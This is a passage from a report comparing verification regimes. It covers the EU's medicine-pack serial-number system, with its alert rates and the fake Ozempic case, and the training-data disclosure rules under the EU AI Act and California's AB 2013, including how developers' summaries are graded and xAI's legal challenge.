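Suppose a counterfeiter photographs a genuine box and prints its code on 200 fake ones. The first of the 201 boxes that a pharmacy dispenses passes the check, and their shared number becomes inactive. The other 200 then raise alerts at any connected pharmacy, whatever route they took to get there. A bottle that a patient sold back to a dealer, like some of the HIV medicines in the American case, would also fail, because a pharmacy had already dispensed it.

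The first box scanned may be a fake, in which case the alert comes later, when a pharmacist scans the genuine one. But to get all 200 fakes past the scanners, the counterfeiter would need 200 different active numbers and would have to sell each fake before a pharmacy dispensed the pack it copied. If an invented number has a one in ten thousand chance of being valid, 200 of them have at most a 2 per cent chance of including a valid one.

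Checks by wholesalers are weaker because a wholesaler usually verifies a number without decommissioning it. The rules allow unlimited checks of this kind while the number is active, so all 200 copies could pass through warehouses, and the duplication would be detected only at the pharmacy.

As in the United States, a valid number doesn't confirm what is in the pack. If someone replaces the tablets in a pack that no pharmacy has dispensed, only the seal can reveal the swap. The European Commission's 2024 review of the system, *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products*, found that the lack of precise requirements for designing and checking seals can make them less effective.

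### Alerts since the launch

The system covers 10 billion packs a year and about 124,000 pharmacies, according to Mjaanes's *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (2025). Mjaanes manages the organisation of that name (EMVO), which runs the central hub. *EMVO and EMVS Update*, by his colleague Queirós, gives a figure of about 14 billion transactions a year, which is higher than the number of packs because people may scan a pack more than once. In Germany alone, pharmacies and other users made about 50 million transactions a week in 2025, according to ABDA's *securPharm* (2026).

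Seven months after the launch, about 3 per cent of scans were producing false alerts, according to EMVO figures in the trade news report *Track & Trace*. At that rate, a pharmacy that scanned 300 packs a day would have had nine false alerts daily. By February 2022 the alert rate was 0.18 per cent, but TraceLink, a company that sells tracing software, noted that EMVO had changed its method of calculation in 2021, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Queirós gave a rate of 0.08 per cent for December 2025, which would mean one alert every four days at the same pharmacy. EMVO's target is below 0.05 per cent.

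The Commission lists three main causes of the alerts: mistakes in the data that companies upload, scanner problems, and pharmacies decommissioning the same pack twice. It does not give the share of alerts from each. *FMD in Ireland*, by Mac Namee, describes how a pack can be decommissioned twice when one pharmacy decommissions it and then lends it to another, which scans it again and gets an alert. Hospitals often cause the same problem, because the law lets them decommission packs on delivery. The lender can reactivate the pack's number, but only within ten days.

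### How many alerts are real

Very few alerts lead to a confirmed fake. The Commission reported in July 2024 that EMA knew of 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines since 2019. The figure covers only medicines the EU licenses centrally. National authorities handle the rest, and they classify cases so differently that the Commission could not add them up. A single case can also involve hundreds of packs.

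Some arithmetic shows what this means for a pharmacist who sees an alert. Suppose that 10,000 fake packs reach a scanner each year and that every one raises an alert. This is a generous guess, since even if each of the 11 cases had involved a thousand packs, the average would be only about 2,000 a year. With 14 billion scans a year, the results at different alert rates would be:

| Alert rate | Alerts a year | Alerts for each fake pack |
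|---|---|---|
| 3% (Europe, autumn 2019) | 420 million | 42,000 |
| 0.08% (Europe, December 2025) | 11.2 million | 1,120 |
| 0.05% (upper limit of EMVO's target) | 7 million | 700 |
| 0.01% (Finland, 2025) | 1.4 million | 140 |

Even at the December 2025 rate, more than 99.9 per cent of alerts are false. Fakes are so rare that, for half of all alerts to be real, the system could make only one false alert in about 1.4 million scans.

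The alerts are still informative. On the same assumptions, a random scan has a one in 1.4 million chance of involving a fake, and an alert raises that to one in 1,120. Somebody then has to investigate, which is practical only if there are few alerts. Finland's verification body, Fimvo (2026), reports about 450,000 verifications on a typical weekday and roughly one alert per 10,000. That is about 45 alerts a day for the whole country, compared with 13,500 at the 2019 European rate.

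### Pharmacies that stopped listening

To maintain the supply of medicines after the launch, EMVO promoted "stabilisation periods". During these periods, pharmacists could dispense a pack despite an alert if its packaging looked right on careful inspection. Countries extended them several times. Ireland ended its period in May 2022, and its pharmacists must now rule out falsification before they supply a pack that raised an alert. In March 2024, six countries still let pharmacies dispense packs despite an alert.

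Some pharmacists avoided alerts by not decommissioning packs. They told researchers that the alerts caused delays and annoyed patients. According to the European Commission, pharmacies and other dispensers failed to decommission 26 per cent of packs in September 2023, in breach of EU law. Some of these failures are accidental. Irish pharmacy staff, for example, sometimes leave their software in "verify" mode, which checks a pack's number without decommissioning the pack.

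By December 2025 the decommissioning rate had risen to 90 per cent, but out of 10 billion packs a year, the remaining tenth would be about a billion. Their numbers stay active after the patient has taken the medicine, so a counterfeiter could copy one from a discarded box onto a fake, which would then pass the check.

### The Ozempic pens

On 18 October 2023, EMA warned that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had received fake Ozempic pens with German labels from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. Ozempic is an injectable diabetes drug that many people use to lose weight, and demand had caused a shortage. The fake packs had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When they were scanned, the system showed the serial numbers as inactive, presumably because pharmacies had already dispensed the originals.

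The scan mattered because the fakes were difficult or impossible to recognise from the outside, according to *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023) by Austria's medicines regulator, BASG, although the pens inside were a darker blue than real ones. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* (2023) reported that a German official laboratory had found a type of insulin in suspect pens instead of Ozempic's active ingredient, and insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously.

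By then the pens had already passed between wholesalers in the legal trade. German prosecutors investigated a wholesaler near the Swiss border over fakes that included 199 packs from an Austrian wholesaler, according to PTA IN LOVE's *Ozempic-Fälschung*, a report on a German pharmacy news site. Others reached two British wholesalers. MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023) says they came from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, and Fortune's *Wegovy and Ozempic have ignited a gold rush in pharma* (2024) puts their number at 500. EU rules require wholesalers to scan a pack when they export it, and usually when they buy it from another wholesaler. The German and Austrian authorities found that the wholesalers involved had not followed required procedures, including security measures, so somebody probably skipped a scan or ignored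 the result.

Germany's regulator later said it had found no more packs with the falsified serial number and no fakes with other numbers, according to PTA IN LOVE. This suggests that the counterfeiters also made detection easier by putting very few numbers on a large number of boxes. If each box had carried a different active number, many more fakes might have passed the scan.

Several Austrian patients needed hospital treatment after using suspected fakes, with symptoms that included low blood sugar and seizures. According to BASG, investigators traced the affected batch to a doctor, who had probably got the pens from a source other than a pharmacy. In October, EMA had seen no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed fakes. That reassurance may have been premature, because a safety letter BASG published on 2 November mentions pharmacies among the places where falsified products had been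 found.

### Gaps between countries and outside pharmacies

Every country connects to the same hub, but each national authority supervises its own part of the system differently. All 19 authorities that answered a survey for the European Commission used the databases to investigate suspected fakes, but only 12 used them for supervision. In March 2024, alert rates in seven countries ranged from 0.16 per cent to 1.17 per cent, with the highest in Liechtenstein. Almost every pharmacy had connected to the system, but about a tenth of hospitals and other healthcare institutions had not.

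Italy and Greece already had their own systems for checking packs, so the EU gave them until 9 February 2025 to join. Belgium had the same option but joined at the start. Queirós lists Greece under 2025 and Italy under 2026, which would put Italy at least ten months past its deadline. Pharmacies in both countries were not connected for the system's first six years, so a copied code could not raise an alert there.

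Most of the fakes that authorities detect are outside the legal trade, often on unauthorised websites. No pharmacist scans a pack that arrives by post from such a site. Fox's *Over 750,000 illegal medicines detained in 2025* reports that Ireland's regulator detained 763,027 tablets, capsules and other units of illegal medicine that year. They included nearly 14,000 packages that individuals had bought, almost three times as many as the year before. Many were supposedly GLP-1 drugs, the group that includes Ozempic. If the scanners push counterfeiters out of pharmacies, some may sell online instead, and the pharmacy figures would not show it.

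### Who runs the databases and who pays

The drug industry runs the system. Under the European Commission's regulation, manufacturers and licence holders must set up non-profit bodies to manage the databases, and manufacturers bear the cost. EMVO runs the hub, and national organisations run the country databases. Wholesalers and pharmacies can join these bodies for free, and regulators can hold up to a third of the seats on their boards. Pharmacies still need staff time and scanners, which are not part of the shared system. In an Irish survey cited by the review *Assessing knowledge, attitudes, and practices and demand-side interventions*, 80 per cent of pharmacists said the rules had made patients wait longer.

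One weakness of the arrangement is that the companies that pay for the databases also cause some of the false alerts through upload errors. The Commission complains mainly about slow decisions. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists on the governing boards disagree, sometimes over how to use the data, and contracts with software suppliers do not guarantee quick changes. Each company also owns the records of its own scans, and the database managers need its permission to read them unless they are investigating a suspected fake. National authorities have a right to the full history of a number, but in practice they cannot immediately get the part held in other countries.

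The Commission defends the model by arguing that it lets the trade organise itself, and reports that authorities and companies in every member state consider the two-level design workable. The confidentiality rules also protect pharmacies, whose scans would show competitors and suppliers exactly what they sell. The industry bodies have not always resisted supervision. In 2019, when a quarter of pharmacies, wholesalers and other users had yet to connect, EMVO's own members asked national authorities to start inspecting them.

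## The European Union's public summary of training content

The EU relies on a description of a model's training content that the developer writes and publishes itself. Nobody keeps a central database for checking AI models like the one European pharmacists use to check packs of medicine.

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained them on. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The rule also applies to open-source models. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights.

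Developers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025). The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It leaves out documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

### What goes on the form

| Part of the form | What the developer provides |
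|---|---|
| Model identification | Its name and contact details, the exact model version, any model this one is based on, and the date of release in the EU |
| Kinds and amounts of data | Text, images, audio or video, with a size range for each; types of content, languages and the latest collection date |
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" ones, a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the kinds of data |
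| Other private datasets | Names if the public already knows of them, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, types of site and a list of the most relevant domains |
| User data | Yes or no for chats with the model, yes or no for other products, and a description of those products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, information about any others |
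| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or of answers written by paid workers |
| Processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content |

For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two models in the middle range could differ ten-thousandfold in the amount of text, and the top range has no upper limit. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, notes that the ranges often group very different models together. Open Future had proposed exact figures on size and composition, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticizes the Commission for choosing ranges instead. Without such figures, a reader can't work out what share of the data is synthetic, licensed or personal.

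A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used in training. At most 33 text datasets can count as large, and possibly none will. A developer that used 40 public text datasets of equal size, each 2.5 per cent of the total, wouldn't have to name any of them. The Commission did rule out splitting a large dataset into pieces to get below the limit.

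The domain list is the most specific item on the form. The developer must list "the top 10 % of all domain names" (website names such as example.com), ranked by "the size of the content scraped". Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

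If a large developer used pages from 10 million domains, its list would name one million of them, probably including every major newspaper, and omit the other 9 million. A poet with a small personal website would very likely not find it on the list. The Commission recommends that developers answer people like her who ask whether a particular domain was scraped, but answering is voluntary.

The list also covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Many developers take web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive that counts as a public dataset, so they must name the archive but not the websites in it. If one developer scrapes a newspaper directly and another gets the same articles from Common Crawl, only the first might have to name the newspaper.

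### What a developer may keep secret

Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the Commission should take account of trade secrets. The developer can therefore leave out the individual works it used, the proportions of its sources, and its precise methods of selecting data. It also doesn't have to name the companies that sold it licences, or any private dataset that isn't already publicly known.

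The Commission asks for so little information about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about the use. This is fair to publishers, but it is less helpful to a freelance writer whose publisher sold the licence, or to a downstream user who wants to know how much of the data is licensed.

The secrecy of other private datasets is harder to justify on the same ground. These include collections from data brokers, where the rights holders may not have agreed to anything. A songwriter whose lyrics are in such a collection would learn only that the developer had bought, for example, "text" that includes copyrighted content.

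Orr (2026) raises a different objection in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that disclosure rules like the EU's and California's won't make developers accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind their systems stay hidden. Even a perfect list of sources would not show why the developer kept one page and threw out another.

### Deadlines, powers and fines

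The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* allows gaps in the summaries of these older models if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided the developer states and justifies each gap. A developer that continues training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly changes the summary.

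Industry asked for more time. In June 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, but according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), the main delay applied to high-risk AI systems, whose rules moved to December 2027 and August 2028. *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, from the law blog IP and Legal Filings, notes that the date for training summaries stayed the same.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the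 percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### What the Office will and won't check

The European Commission writes in its explanatory notice that the AI Office "may verify whether the Template has been filled in correctly". The Office will do this "without performing a work-by-work assessment" and won't check whether the developer used specific content.

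A novelist who believes that a developer used a pirated copy of her book to train a model can't find out from such a review whether she is right. The Commission suggests mediation or the courts.

A completed form can also contain false answers. If a developer trained on its users' chats but ticked "No", a reviewer who looked only at the form would find nothing missing. The Office can demand the internal records behind an answer, and the Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the Office's formal requests. But the Commission has not promised to compare summaries with records routinely. It asks developers to report accurately and in good faith.

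The Office also has limited staff. Agence Europe reported that it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*). Borak reported that the Office was expected to deal first with issues such as safety and security.

### A year without summaries from the large developers

For months after the obligation began, the best-known companies published no summaries. When Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, they found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that was not labeled a public summary. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral, a French developer, had not replied.

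Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the companies were presumably exploiting the year in which the rule applied but the Commission couldn't enforce it. The dates fit that explanation. Google last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, on 2 July. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

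### How the AI Accountability Lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Their method breaks the form into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0) and multiplies the score by a weight, so that naming a dataset counts for more than giving a minor detail. A second person checks the scores.

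The results feed into two grades. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. "Usefulness" combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether a reader could act on the information.

The lab's grading counts optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a company can lose marks for omitting something the law doesn't require. The totals depend heavily on the weighting. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but in AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the plain average for usefulness would be about 58 per cent, not the published 47.5. A difference of one letter grade probably means little.

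The most misleading label is "correctness", for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary scored almost 87 per cent. The evaluators had no access to the training data, and took off marks for faults such as a badly formatted date or a missing link. The score therefore measures how well OpenAI followed the form, not whether its answers are true.

### The results in August 2026

Five days after enforcement began, the lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It had found 39 summaries but graded only 38. It judged that another 20 models needed a summary but didn't have one. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

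Finding the documents took a lot of searching. OpenAI had put its summaries behind a general help page about the AI Act, although the Commission wants them clearly visible and published alongside the model. Google used one document for a whole family of models. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab admitted that this might be legal if Sol was only a modified version of Luna.

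Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl is published as dated snapshots, so nobody can look up which pages a developer had without knowing the date. The lab's complaint seems justified, because the form lists Common Crawl snapshots as an example of a public dataset, and developers are supposed to link to each large public dataset. The lab also found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Mistral also hadn't named its crawler, which makes it harder for website owners to block it.

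Some answers were too vague to commit the developer to anything. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. The lab noted that xAI, in the summary for its Grok model, didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, one of the Commission's examples of what developers should remove.

Small open-source teams did much better. Apertus, a Swiss model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues take this as evidence that well-funded companies could do the same. They have a point about the domain list, which a large company could export from its crawling records. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the usefulness questions about private, scraped and user data did not apply to Apertus, so it had fewer chances to lose marks. Bria, an image model whose developer says it trained only on licensed data,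 got an A for usefulness partly because the form requires so little information about licences.

### Two summaries compared with the findings

Two of the most prominent summaries are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
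| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, no version | Common Crawl, no version; unnamed datasets from platforms like GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Commercial licences | "Other" | Yes, for text and images |
| Most relevant domains | Kinds of site, no names | Kinds of site, no names |
| Chats with the model | No | Yes |
| Data from other products | Yes | Yes |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | Kinds of model, no names |

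Both support the lab's findings about Common Crawl and domains. Anthropic answered the question about domains partly by listing ".com, .org, and .net", which are endings shared by millions of addresses. Google similarly listed categories of websites for its Gemma 4 model (educational, government, legal and research) without naming any site.

The form gives a choice of yes or no on commercial licences, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to private archives. For private datasets, it wrote that it had worked with third parties on data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* opens its answer to the same question with the same sentence, except for the names of the company and the model. The wording is so general that readers learn little about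 either company's private datasets.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "No" for data from user interactions with the model and "Yes" for data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as sources. One possible explanation is that nobody outside the company had chatted with GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the conversations were with earlier models. A reader who stopped at the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used people's chats.

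OpenAI also gives the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although the company did not exist until 2015. It may have included material that someone else collected, or used the dates of the pages rather than the dates it crawled them. A reviewer who checked only whether the field contained two dates would miss this discrepancy.

Anthropic's "Yes" on user chats is relevant to the enzyme dispute. In the summary, published two months earlier, Anthropic explains that it may train on chats and coding sessions if users submit feedback or otherwise allow it. This does not necessarily contradict the company's September statement, which didn't specify the version of Claude or define "user transcripts". Mestre could not settle the matter from the form, which doesn't require Anthropic to say which users' data it took or how much.

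### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Office had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among those contacted. A company that ignores a first request gets a second,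 and can face a fine if it ignores that too.

By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, about twice as many as in August. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary that the lab could find, but it has since found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The number of models the lab judged to lack a summary also rose, from 20 to 46. Part of that rise may be due to the lab's stated plan to start counting closely related models, such as Luna and Sol, separately.

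The documents have not become much more informative. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra summary a month after enforcement began, and the AI Accountability Lab gave it a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab gave the same grades to the other five OpenAI summaries it has assessed, including the one for GPT-5.5. So far, companies seem to have responded to the prospect of a fine by filling in the form, but not by naming the websites they used. The lab says the Office's investigation is still under way.

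### What companies that build on a model receive

Companies that intend to integrate a model into their own AI systems are entitled to more than the public summary. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer must give them documentation that explains the model's abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include information about the training data "where applicable", such as its type, where it came from and how the developer curated it.

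A firm that wants to build a tool for sorting job applications might learn from the documentation that the training data is mostly English web text. That would be a good reason to test the tool on applications from people who write in other languages. The documentation is useful for this even if it is incomplete, because the tests will give the firm its own evidence.

The firm would take a greater risk by promising its customers that the model contains no personal data from job websites. The developer writes the documentation, may withhold trade secrets from it, and doesn't have to attach evidence the firm could check. If the statement were false, the documentation might help the firm show that it acted in good faith, or support a claim against the developer if their contract allows one.

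An office that only uses a chatbot isn't building an AI system, so it doesn't receive this documentation and has only the public summary. Developers of free and open-source models are generally exempt from providing the documentation, but they still have to publish the summary.

A firm that thinks the documentation is inadequate can complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a special channel for such complaints, which also accepts complaints about copyright policies and cybersecurity. The Office launched a separate tool for whistleblowers, who may be more useful to it because an employee who has worked with the data can know about a source that no document mentions.

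If the firm retrains the model so extensively that it legally becomes the developer of a new one, it must publish its own summary. That summary covers only the data the firm added and refers readers to the original developer's summary for the rest. A hospital that buys the new model may therefore have two summaries to read, and the firm can vouch from its own records only for the one it wrote.

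## California's training data disclosure law

California also requires developers to publicly describe their training data, but it provides no template and names no agency to read the descriptions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main requirements are in section 3111 of the state's Civil Code.

### Who must publish, and what

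The law covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that the public in California can use. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer must post documentation on its website before it releases or substantially modifies such a system. The duty applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, therefore advises companies that adapt other developers' models to check whether they must publish documentation too.

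FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists three exemptions: systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity. Small companies and open models get no general exemption.

The developer must publish "a high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses at least twelve topics. Some of these go further than the EU form. For example, California requires the sources or owners of the datasets, with no exception for small datasets or trade secrets. But the law doesn't specify how precise an answer has to be. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. Shen and colleagues recount how a committee changed this to a high-level summary after critics raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets. The Senate version then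 let developers give the number of data points in general ranges.

The law does not require anyone to audit the summary, and developers can choose its format. Shen and colleagues point out that California's earlier privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format, and that critics called them "functionally useless".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public generative systems in under 300 words. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the topics one by one. Goodwin quotes parts of it, and so does Johnston's critical review, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, which was written when Claude Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's latest public model.

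| What the law asks for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers | Public web pages, third parties, users who opted in, paid labellers |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety data |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | "May be protected by copyright"; some in the public domain | "May include" others' intellectual property; some in the public domain |
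| Bought or licensed | Data from partners; no mention of licences | Data from commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | "May include" | Present "incidentally" in web data |
| Aggregate consumer information | "May include" | "May include", if it is in the web pages or acquired datasets |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Tools that obscure sensitive data, where appropriate |
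| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model; refers readers to each model's system card |
| Date of first use | 2021 | None given |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

On the remaining topic, how the data serves the system's purpose, OpenAI says the data helps its systems understand language and the world, which would be true of almost any text. Neither company names a dataset.

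Google published a short statement that covers products from its advertising service to Search, YouTube and Gemini. Shen and colleagues quote its admission that the datasets may contain copyrighted material, which Google uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". That wording doesn't reveal how much of the material Google has a licence for and how much it uses because it believes the law allows it.

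### Which sentences an outsider can check

The most common answer in these documents is "may include". The law requires developers to state *whether* the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted works, but that answer is true whatever they contain. Johnston makes this complaint about Anthropic's answer on consumer information. A verifier can't test such an answer because no evidence could prove it wrong.

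Numbers and dates are more useful. Anthropic discloses "billions of tokens," but its EU summary for Claude Opus 5 gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The phrase is not strictly false, since 10 trillion is ten thousand billion, but a reader who took it to mean 10 billion would underestimate the amount by a factor of at least a thousand.

OpenAI's dates raise similar questions. In its California disclosure, the company says it started collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives 2013 as the start of its crawling. The company also says in the California disclosure that it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released GPT-3, a language model trained largely on web pages, in 2020. The 2021 date could be right if it refers only to datasets behind the systems the law covers. An outsider can spot these mismatches but can't tell from them which dates are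 right.

Anyone can check whether an answer is missing. Johnston followed Anthropic's reference to its system cards and found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

Finding a source that a developer has left out is much harder. Johnston noticed that Anthropic's list of sources doesn't include scanned books, although the company hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. The list also leaves out the pirate libraries from which Anthropic downloaded books. Johnston knew about the pirated books because of a lawsuit. Their absence would matter under AB 2013 only if Anthropic used them to train a system that the law covers. Johnston also acknowledges that the scanned books might count as third-party data if an outside company did the scanning.

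Website owners can test a developer's statements about its crawler themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes other Anthropic documents, which say that the company's crawler respects "robots.txt", a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, and that site owners can easily identify its visits. A web server normally logs each request along with the name that the visitor gives. A newspaper could search its logs for Anthropic's crawler to see whether the crawler had opened a forbidden page. It couldn't use the logs to identify a crawler that gave a false name, or to find copies of its articles that Anthropic got from somebody else.

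### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California in December 2025. In January it asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies heavily on trade secrets. Developers compete to find good data that their rivals don't use, the company argues, so publishing its sources would give competitors a roadmap. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and since 1984 the Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property.

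The company also argues that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to publish information about its models. It says that consumers care how a model performs, and that only competitors would benefit from the technical details. Finally, it argues that the law is too vague to follow. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports the complaint's example of a developer who can't tell whether "the Internet" is an adequate answer about sources or whether it has to mention the Library of Congress.

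In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a high-level summary would expose a secret. If xAI had invented a better way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining the method. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for statements as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to count as trade secrets.

He does see some merit in xAI's position. California could argue that publication is a condition of doing business in the state, but a company can't now withdraw a system it offered in 2022. Confidential disclosure to regulators could also serve some of the public interest.

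xAI has weakened its own position by publishing. It posted a California disclosure that lists broad groups of sources, and xAI's EU summary for Grok 4.5 names its crawler. It can hardly claim that those facts are still secret, although it can argue that California might demand more.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. The law blog post *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the decision at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. The state therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and isn't more extensive than necessary, an easier test than the strict one xAI wanted. He also found the list of topics clear enough, and remarked that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own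 complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, and wrote that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are little use to consumers. The disclosures published so far would help xAI make that case. Bernal's example of a useful disclosure was one that would let consumers find out whether a model was trained on certain medical data. Neither OpenAI's summary nor the published extracts from Anthropic's include that information.

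xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the arguments. California says that the law asks only for factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends.

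The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their disclosures. The court is considering only whether to block enforcement temporarily, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, might undermine transparency rules unrelated to training data.

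California's defence may also make the law harder to enforce strictly. If the state insists that a general description is enough, it will find it harder to tell OpenAI later that "publicly available data" is too general.

### Why a developer may prefer to say little

Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a disclosure law requires and what anyone can make companies do. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state's attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues write that the state government has little expertise in AI. The California Department of Justice has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures, according to Popular AI.

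How much a company might pay depends on what a court counts as one violation. If each of the twelve topics counted as one violation, a developer that published nothing about one model would face a maximum penalty of $30,000. If the court instead counted each affected customer as a violation, the maximum could be much higher. In the EU, the maximum penalty for a similar failure is at least €15 million.

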